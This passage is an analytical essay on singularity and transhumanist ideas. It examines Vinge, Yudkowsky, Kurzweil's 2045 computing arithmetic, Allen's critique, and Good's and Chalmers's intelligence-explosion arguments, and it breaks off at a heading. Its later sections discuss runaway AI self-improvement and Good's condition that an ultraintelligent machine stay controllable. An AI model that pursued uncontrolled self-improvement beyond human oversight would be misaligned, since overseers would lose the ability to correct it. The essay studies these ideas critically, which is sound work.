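# Transhumanism, the Technological Singularity and the Line Between Transhumanism and Posthumanism

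## What "singularity", "transhuman" and "posthuman" mean

The technological singularity is a proposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody can predict life after it from life before it. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits, for instance by ending ageing or raising intelligence. Posthumanism is a group of theories, mostly from philosophy and literary studies, that reject the humanist view of humans as separate, sovereign and superior beings.

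These terms involve two disputes. The first is whether accelerating technology will bring a discontinuity, meaning a break from the previous trend, or only more of the fast change people already live with. The second is what should come after the human being as we know it. Transhumanists want more capable beings, while posthumanists want a different understanding of the beings we already are.

A view about the singularity, which is a forecast, settles little about transhumanism, which is an ideal. The two disputes are easy to confuse because some technologies that might bring on a singularity, such as links between brains and computers, are also ways of enhancing people. Many of the same writers also took part in both disputes, and both sets of arguments use the word "posthuman". In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) reports that transhumanists themselves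 disagree about the singularity. Some think it likely, while others expect no very sudden change from artificial intelligence. He writes that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies" as superintelligence or mind uploading (copying or moving a mind from a brain to a computer). Believing in the singularity doesn't make someone a transhumanist either, and the writer who did most to spread the idea thought it might end in human extinction.

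### Where the word "singularity" comes from

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in human life in a brief passage of *John von Neumann*, a memoir for a mathematical journal. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

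Ulam's text does not clearly establish that the idea was von Neumann's, though later writers tend to credit him outright, as the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), from Letters from Prometheus, does. The famous sentence follows a direct quotation from von Neumann, but it is Ulam's own summary of a conversation, and he does not make clear who used the word "singularity". It is also unclear how technically either man meant it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, which suggests unpredictability more than infinite speed.

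Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, added thinking machines to Ulam's idea. Vinge's list of his own writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published attempt at the subject. The version people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

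The argument rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would outpace us in the same way, and it could design even better minds. Vinge saw four ways such a mind could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

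Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left. He gave specific dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He expected that if machine minds proved impossible, or needed vastly more computing power than most experts supposed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design.

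Vinge thought it would take more than faster thinking to make the future impossible to foresee. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak" superhumanity, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. "Strong" superhumanity would differ from us as we differ from dogs.

Vinge thought the conversation Ulam reported was about "normal progress" rather than superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Later in the same essay, however, he calls the "intellectual runaway" its essence. These are different things, since someone might build a superhuman mind that never builds a better one.

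### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, tried to clear this up in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He identified three separate schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger version of it.

The accelerating change school observes that people expect about as much change as they have lived through, and argues that they should expect more because technological advances speed up further advances. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The school's best-known member is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects humans to merge with machines by 2045.

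Vinge's view of the singularity is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, so a world with better brains will differ in kind from ours. In the strong version, that world is impossible to predict, because you would have to be as smart as those brains to know what they will do. Similarly, you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

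An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next more effective. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Yudkowsky's definition also includes people who use brain implants to design better ones. In his strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process has produced minds far beyond ours.

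Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The forecaster then denies the event horizon by making any prediction at all, and denies the intelligence explosion by assuming that the old pace continues after the arrival of minds that run at the speed of transistors.

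Even the core claims can be true separately. The conversation that Ulam recorded describes accelerating change alone, with ordinary people doing all the inventing. An event horizon could occur alone if, after a century of stagnation, geneticists raised a few hundred people far brighter than anyone now alive, who then found no way to make anyone brighter still. No acceleration would have come before them and no runaway would follow, but the rest of us could not predict what they would do next.

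Present-day research on the intelligence explosion mostly does without the event horizon. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback loops in AI software, in chip technology and in chip production, and predicts that AI will probably take over the software work first and chip production last. That is a forecast of how an explosion would unfold, which the strong event horizon would rule out. Suddenness is a further question again. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" and still expects a slow takeoff, according to a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity…*

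The strong event horizon is the weakest of these claims. A poor chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge did not hold to it strictly either, since his essay goes on to describe post-singularity minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at enormous bandwidth. Enthusiasts disputed the point early on. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued with Vinge and Yudkowsky over whether we could understand posthumans at all.

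### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematical metaphor has also caused confusion. Exponential growth does not imply a singularity, although people often say that technology is heading for one because it grows exponentially.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and doubles every (ln 2)/*k* years. It becomes very large but is finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity rises. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and the solution is *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)). As the time *t* approaches the fixed date *T*, the denominator goes to zero and *x* goes to infinity. The same thing happens whenever the growth rate is proportional to a power of *x* above 1.

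The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 and take twenty years to double for the first time. On the hyperbolic path, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Level reached | Year, exponential growth | Year, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |
| 1,048,576 | 400 | 39.99996 |
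| infinity | never | 40 |

The hyperbolic quantity passes 1,024 two weeks before the end of year 40 and passes a million with about twenty minutes to go. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, either because something runs out or because whatever produced the curve stops operating. A forecaster cannot tell from the formula what will happen instead.

An exponential curve has no special date, because any stretch of it is a scaled copy of any other. Anyone who expects a singularity on an exponential path must therefore date it by a separate threshold, such as the year when machines surpass human brains. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is based on such a threshold.

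The usual vocabulary does not match the distinction between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he also described each generation of minds producing the next in less time than the last took, which fits the hyperbolic column better. Yudkowsky's chain reaction is exponential only if every round takes the same time. An intelligence explosion can be overwhelming in practice without a mathematical singularity.

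### From Huxley to the transhumanist movement

The word "transhumanism" predates Vinge and has religious origins. Dante coined the Italian verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for the *Divine Comedy*, and in 1940 the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote about the transhumanism of Saint Paul. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) relays a suggestion that the British evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley may have picked up the word from Lighthall. It dates Huxley's use of the word to a 1951 lecture and rejects the 1927 date given in several standard academic articles. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) describes how Huxley sketched the idea in February 1951 as a new religion for the future.

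The best-known statement of transhumanism is Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), which opens a collection. Huxley calls for better education, beautiful cities, a population policy and techniques for spiritual experience, rather than implants. He cautiously defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

Negro (2025), in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, follows earlier scholars in finding no trace in Huxley of breaking human limits or of a being beyond the human. That seems too strong. In a 1951 text quoted by the website Critical Posthumanism, Huxley defines transhumanism as humanity "attempting to overcome its limitations". His 1957 essay lacks the engineering of modern transhumanism, but it ends by promising an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's.

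Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) gave rise to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, taught at the New School in New York in the 1960s. According to a wiki article on doc.surf, he began at that time to use "transhuman" for people whose technology, habits and outlook put them partway to becoming posthuman. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* followed in 1989. The British philosopher Max More began setting out transhumanist principles in 1990. The Extropy Institute was founded in 1992, by Negro's dating, and the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998.

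### The two senses of "posthuman"

Posthumanism began separately, in a piece of academic theatre. In 1977 the literary scholar Ihab Hassan published "Prometheus as Performer: Toward a Posthumanist Culture?", a mock masque whose characters are kinds of text. One character, Text, announces that five hundred years of humanism may be ending. Scholars often quote the line as Hassan's own prophecy. In *Posthumanism and the 'posterizing impulse'*, Jansen, Leeuwenkamp and Urricelqui (2021) point out that another character, Mythotext, replies that imagination and technology have worked together since the cave paintings of Lascaux, so belief in a new age is mostly short-sighted. They read Hassan as commenting ironically on the present rather than claiming that a new era had begun.

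Hassan did not keep the vocabularies apart either. The Georgia Review, which printed the masque, lists another essay by him from one year later, titled "Toward a Transhumanized Earth". Some scholars now use "posthumanism" as an umbrella term that includes transhumanism. Negro relays the useful point that the word can be read either as "posthuman-ism", a doctrine about posthumans, or as "post-humanism", whatever comes after humanism.

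Transhumanists use "posthuman" for a being whose capacities far exceed any present human's. Creating one would require new technology, probably a great deal of it. Posthumanists use the word for a way of understanding ourselves as embodied, dependent and mixed with animals and machines. Adopting this view requires people to change their idea of what a human is, but not their bodies.

The sentence "We are already posthuman" is false by definition in the capability sense, because no present human can far exceed every present human. In the critical sense it may be true, even of a farmer who has never owned a telephone. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles used the past tense in the title of her 1999 book, *How We Became Posthuman*, but the book gives no date when humans became posthuman in the capability sense.

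## Kurzweil's case for a merger with machines by 2045

Kurzweil, whose inventions include machines that recognise text and speech and who now works at Google, expects people to merge with machines by 2045. The merger would make people posthuman in the capability sense by connecting their brains to computers far more powerful than brains. He bases the date on a theory of why technology speeds up and an estimate of how much computing a brain does. His further claim about how brains and computers will join has much less evidence behind it.

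### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage tends to arrive sooner than the last. For instance, engineers use computers to design chips, which then go into the computers they use to design the next chips. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and lists milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web as evidence that both accelerate. Spending creates a second feedback loop, because people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and the extra spending speeds up its improvement.

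He turns both loops into a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. It follows that d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now let total spending grow exponentially too, at a rate *g*, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to spending times *V*. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*gt*)*W*, and its solution is

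*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)].

This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth it stays finite on every date. The formula printed in the essay is a mistake, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the curve Kurzweil fits to the data is a true double exponential. He accordingly writes that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity", and that the break in history will look like one only to people with our present brains.

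The model's result depends heavily on the first assumption, which Kurzweil calls conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But the model does not allow for improvement getting harder as engineers use up the easy ideas. If *V* rose only with the square root of *W*, the first loop would make computing power per dollar rise in a straight line rather than exponentially.

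Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits. A new approach, which he calls a paradigm, then takes over. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found five successive paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to become the sixth paradigm.

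Randy Isaac of IBM thought Moore's law might be just a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil answers him by pointing to the long period of progress in computing before chips. Chipmakers may well have steered towards a target they all knew about, but nobody set one for the earlier relay machines.

It is less clear why a new technology must always take over when the S-curve of an old one levels off. Kurzweil argues that a rabbit population stops growing when it runs out of grass, but technology feeds on its own growing order and on human ingenuity, which are "relatively unbounded". The physical limits are also very high, but that does not guarantee a way to reach them. Letters from Prometheus points out that the fastest means of transport has barely got faster in the seventy years since jet airliners arrived. No successor has followed that S-curve, although the field has had plenty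 of ingenuity and money.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The law also yields Kurzweil's most quoted figure, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the tenth brings 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800, so Kurzweil's figure is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude given his assumption.

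In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted twenty years' worth of progress by 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven years. If the interval kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubled every decade, successive intervals would be about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals would keep shrinking, but their total would have no limit, so progress would not become infinite on any date.

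Nobody can count "years of progress," and Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years rests on his own history of how long new paradigms took to establish themselves. Computing power per dollar is much easier to measure, and he uses it to set the 2045 date.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil compares computers with brains by estimating the brain's speed in calculations per second (cps). In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) settled on 10¹⁶ cps for a machine that does what a brain does, and allowed 10¹⁹ cps for one that simulates every neuron in detail. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each come to 10²⁶ cps for the human race.

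He then works out how much new computing capacity the world will build in a year for a trillion dollars. That is a billion times $1,000 (10¹² ÷ 10³ = 10⁹), so he multiplies what $1,000 buys by a billion.

| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps (10²⁰ with extra measures) | 10²⁶ cps |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New machine capacity per year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
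| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| New machine capacity compared with all brains | 1 to 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

The "extra measures" are chips specialised for one kind of calculation and the use of idle computers across the internet. Kurzweil says the early 2030s will not be the singularity, because they will not profoundly expand our intelligence. He sets the date at 2045 because he thinks a billionfold excess of machine over human intelligence would do so.

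AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs this argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and questions Kurzweil's figure of a billion. It finds no reason why the events of the early 2030s would fail to transform human life while those of the mid-2040s would succeed. The figure could serve as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should already have happened. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the hardware made each year when he wants the total in use, though this matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. A bigger gap in the argument, in its view, is that machines can have some advantages over people, such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at full capacity, without being better overall.

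Kurzweil says that changing the brain estimate even by orders of magnitude moves his dates by only a few years. This is true if computing keeps getting cheaper very fast. The table below shows how far the dates move if price-performance, the computing that a fixed sum buys, doubles every eight months or every sixteen. His 2001 curve reaches the eight-month pace in 2045, and sixteen months is close to the recent pace.

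| Change to the calculation | Doublings | Shift at 8 months | Shift at 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain needs 10¹⁹ cps instead of 10¹⁶ | 10 more | 7 years later | 13 years later |
| The threshold is a million times all brains | 10 fewer | 7 years earlier | 13 years earlier |
| Yearly spending is $10 trillion | 3.3 fewer | 2 years earlier | 4 years earlier |
| Hardware starts 100 times behind schedule | 6.6 more | 4 years later | 9 years later |

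The doubling time matters far more than any of these. For computing per dollar to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps in about thirteen years, it has to double thirty times, or once every five months. From the higher starting figure of 10²⁰, it has to double every eight months. The 2045 date therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, as it had appeared to do in the twentieth century.

In 2005 there was some evidence that computing capacity would grow as fast as Kurzweil's forecast requires. Letters from Prometheus cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López of the world's total computing capacity, which grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. If that acceleration had continued for another four decades, capacity would have reached about the 10³⁵ calculations per second that Kurzweil needs.

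In 2001 Kurzweil put the doubling time for computing per dollar at a year and expected it to fall, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing by 2024 as in 2005. That works out at one doubling every sixteen months or so, a figure that also appears in Live Forever Club's notes on the book. Letters from Prometheus observes that in 2023, even on Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computing he had forecast.

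Kurzweil also now describes the trend differently. In 2001 he stressed that the plot of his 49 machines curved upward on a logarithmic scale. In a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the trend an "absolutely straight line", which on such a scale means ordinary exponential growth. He gave 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine, a rise of about 19 quadrillion times (he said 75 quadrillion), or one doubling every nineteen months on average. If the trend continues at sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computing around 2031 and the whole human race's worth in the mid-2070s.

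The hardware argument for 2045 falls about thirty years short on Kurzweil's own numbers. Specialised chips won't close the gap, because his chart already includes them. The leading chip on it in 2023 was Google's TPU v5e, which was built for AI.

### Joining brains to computers

Cheap computing could produce very capable machines, but people would share in that capability only if something connected the machines to their brains. Kurzweil's long-standing candidate is the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell. In the 2006 article, he predicts that billions of them will travel through the brain's capillaries from about 2030, adding fast virtual connections to the 100 trillion slow ones between our neurons. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a set of reissued essays, stresses that machine intelligence would work in billions of places in the brain at once, rather than through "one thin pipe"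 between a brain and a computer.

In the 2024 book, the extra thinking happens in layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, meaning large remote data centres, and the connection multiplies a brain's computing power by millions. Kurzweil looks to the cloud because it keeps growing, while the skull limits the size of the brain. *New Book*, a review of the sequel, reports that he expects the nanobots in the 2030s and expects entire brains to be uploaded by the early 2040s. When people tell him they would never accept such a thing, he replies that twenty years ago they did not expect to carry a phone everywhere either.

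Kurzweil also insists that the result of the merger will still be human. He argues that the machines will come out of human civilisation and that the urge to exceed our limits is what makes us human. A separate problem is whether someone who goes through the merger remains the same person. He thinks a person is a pattern that persists while its material changes, and he admits that this view leads to puzzles about copies.

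None of this follows from the law of accelerating returns. Cheaper computing does not solve the engineering problem of keeping millions of channels working in living tissue. One obstacle, which *The Singularity Is Near* itself mentions, is that cells called glia grow around a foreign object in the brain and seal it off from the neurons.

The technologies are also not arriving in the order Kurzweil predicted. In 2006 he expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI in 2029. AI has kept roughly to his schedule, but nobody has built a nanobot that links human neurons to a computer. He did allow for the opposite order, in which AI comes first and solves the remaining design problems of nanotechnology, and a merger by 2045 now depends on that happening.

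### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also founded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the forecast in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued mainly that running today's software faster would not make it intelligent. Someone would have to write better software, and they saw no sign that the knowledge needed to do so was growing exponentially.

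AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument down into three possible sources of that software: working out in detail how the brain produces thought, copying a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances in irregular jumps, such as the discovery that the adult brain can rewire itself. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows the parts but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays Allen and Greaves's comparison with a bird, whose flight cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. AI research also seemed to them to be far from the goal and not speeding up.

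They call the reason for this slowness the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. This directly challenges the feedback in Kurzweil's law, in which each advance makes the next one easier.

Kurzweil replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since the article cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. The book discusses software at length. In it, Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and allows about a decade for software to catch up. He argues that brain-scanning resolution doubles every year, that databases of scans double about as fast, and that working models soon follow the data. He also thinks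 the brain is simpler than a count of its parts suggests. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

AI Impacts considered the dispute open because neither side had a good measure of progress in brain science. But Kurzweil's evidence has an obvious weakness, since better scans and bigger databases are inputs to understanding, and he offers no measure showing that understanding grows at the same rate.

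AI then advanced without settling that argument. Engineers took the third of Allen's routes, building something from scratch. They trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and images, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had designed in detail. Neurons inspired the basic idea, but the engineers needed no map of the brain or theory of how people think. By 2024 such systems could write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into working code.

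Allen and Greaves were right that a detailed science of the brain would not arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, but they overestimated how much AI depended on it and underestimated how fast AI research would improve. Kurzweil predicted the timing much better than the method. He called reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for getting the software. But the 2001 essay also describes a scenario close to what happened, in which people train large neural nets to model language, computers learn to read on their own during the 2010s, and people then have them read all the world's literature.

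### The forecasting record

Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy as a reason to trust the later dates. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) breaks down his own review of 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they came true in 2010 or 2011, for a total of 127, or 86 per cent. He marked 17 as partly correct and only 3 as wrong. He thought even some of the wrong ones deserved credit, such as the forecast of self-driving cars, since Google's cars had by then driven more than 200,000 miles in traffic.

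The total depends on what counts as one prediction. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critical article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Kurzweil rated 102 of 108 predictions (94 per cent) from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, arranged a more independent test on the web forum LessWrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a scale from true to false. The volunteers judged 42 per cent true and 46 per cent false, and could not decide on the other 12 per cent. Armstrong thought this pretty good for ten-year predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later used the 1999 book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

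Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), using 105 statements from the same book. This time the volunteers rated 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false, and more than half of all the statements strongly false. Many of the false predictions concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that fully convincing artificial touch covering the whole body would be widely available by 2019.

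The gap between 86 and 42 per cent could have arisen without either side cheating. A comment on the first grading suggests that Kurzweil and Armstrong split the text into predictions at different points and may have interpreted the same grammar differently. For example, a forecast that people "use" a device might be true if it means a few people but false if it means most people. Kurzweil read his predictions more generously, as one would expect of someone grading his own work, so the volunteers' figures are the better guide.

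Many of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, according to Letters from Prometheus, so he was often early rather than simply mistaken. He also deserves credit for writing down dated predictions that other people could check. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* quotes Armstrong's suspicion that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse. That is plausible, though nobody graded a comparable set of other people's predictions.

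Kurzweil's record still gives reason to doubt the 2045 date. His predictions were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten, and he set the 2045 date forty years ahead. He also tends to predict advances in hardware and medicine too early, and because the merger needs both, his date for it is likely to be too early as well.

### The 2029 forecast and the bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is human-level AI by 2029, and it has held up better than most. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of him, quotes him as saying that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". He based the date on the same arithmetic as the singularity, expecting hardware equal to a brain to be available for $1,000 by about 2020 and allowing roughly another decade for the software. By his account, experts at a Stanford conference on the prediction expected it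 to take a hundred years on average, and none of them said thirty. In the 2024 interview, he remarked that most people now expected it before 2029. He kept his date but granted that it would probably happen sooner.

Kurzweil has bet money on a version of this forecast. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030. The formal wording is that by 2029 no machine will have passed the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Kurzweil set out detailed rules in 2002. The bet runs until the end of 2029, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that the two men have settled it early. Kurzweil's side looks much stronger now than when he took it, but for him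 to win, a machine must pass under the agreed rules, not just fool people in ordinary conversation.

### What Kurzweil maintains now

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed what he expects to happen then. In 2005 he described the threshold as the year in which the machine intelligence produced would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. In his 2024 book he describes expanding a person's own computing power millions of times. This would require far less hardware, and it is more personal and closer to what transhumanists mean by exceeding human limits.

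A millionfold extension of the brain would still be expensive if the recent trend continued. With price-performance doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second (cps) in 2045. Extending a 10¹⁶ cps brain a millionfold takes 10²² cps, or roughly $800,000 of hardware per person. The cost would be lower if people shared machines in the cloud or if the brain does less computation than assumed. In the interview, Kurzweil said that matching human abilities takes about a trillion cps, which is 10,000 times less than his 2005 figure unless he meant a trillion per dollar.

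When Ira Flatow of Science Friday asked in June 2024 whether the singularity might come before 2045, Kurzweil said, "I'm sticking with that prediction." He now advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, published in November 2026, he gives no dates but still holds that merging with AI is a natural step for people. He argues that because humans built the machines that use language, those machines are already a way of "expanding who we are".

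## The case for an intelligence explosion

The case for an intelligence explosion rests on feedback from AI systems that improve AI systems. Unlike Kurzweil's argument for a discontinuity, which extends a trend, it does not assume that a past rate of improvement will continue. It depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one come faster or slower, and a few lines of mathematics are enough to find the condition under which the rounds speed up.

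### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

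Good had been developing this argument for some years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, cites a paper Good wrote in 1959 that contains the argument, and Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". In *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

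Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the whole sentence.

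Good's central step is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses us at every intellectual task also surpasses us at designing machines. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each machine needed a century to design a slightly better successor, there would be no intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers's three premises

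The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's paragraph as a formal argument, so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

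1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He deliberately keeps the timing loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

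Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting AI at all. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

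The premise that human-level AI will be built needs less defending now than in 2010. Chalmers wrote that year that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Engineers have since come much of the way there using machine learning, one of the routes he listed.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more accurately isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is a good candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train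 for longer. A critic would have to argue that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level. Either is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence.

### The proportionality thesis

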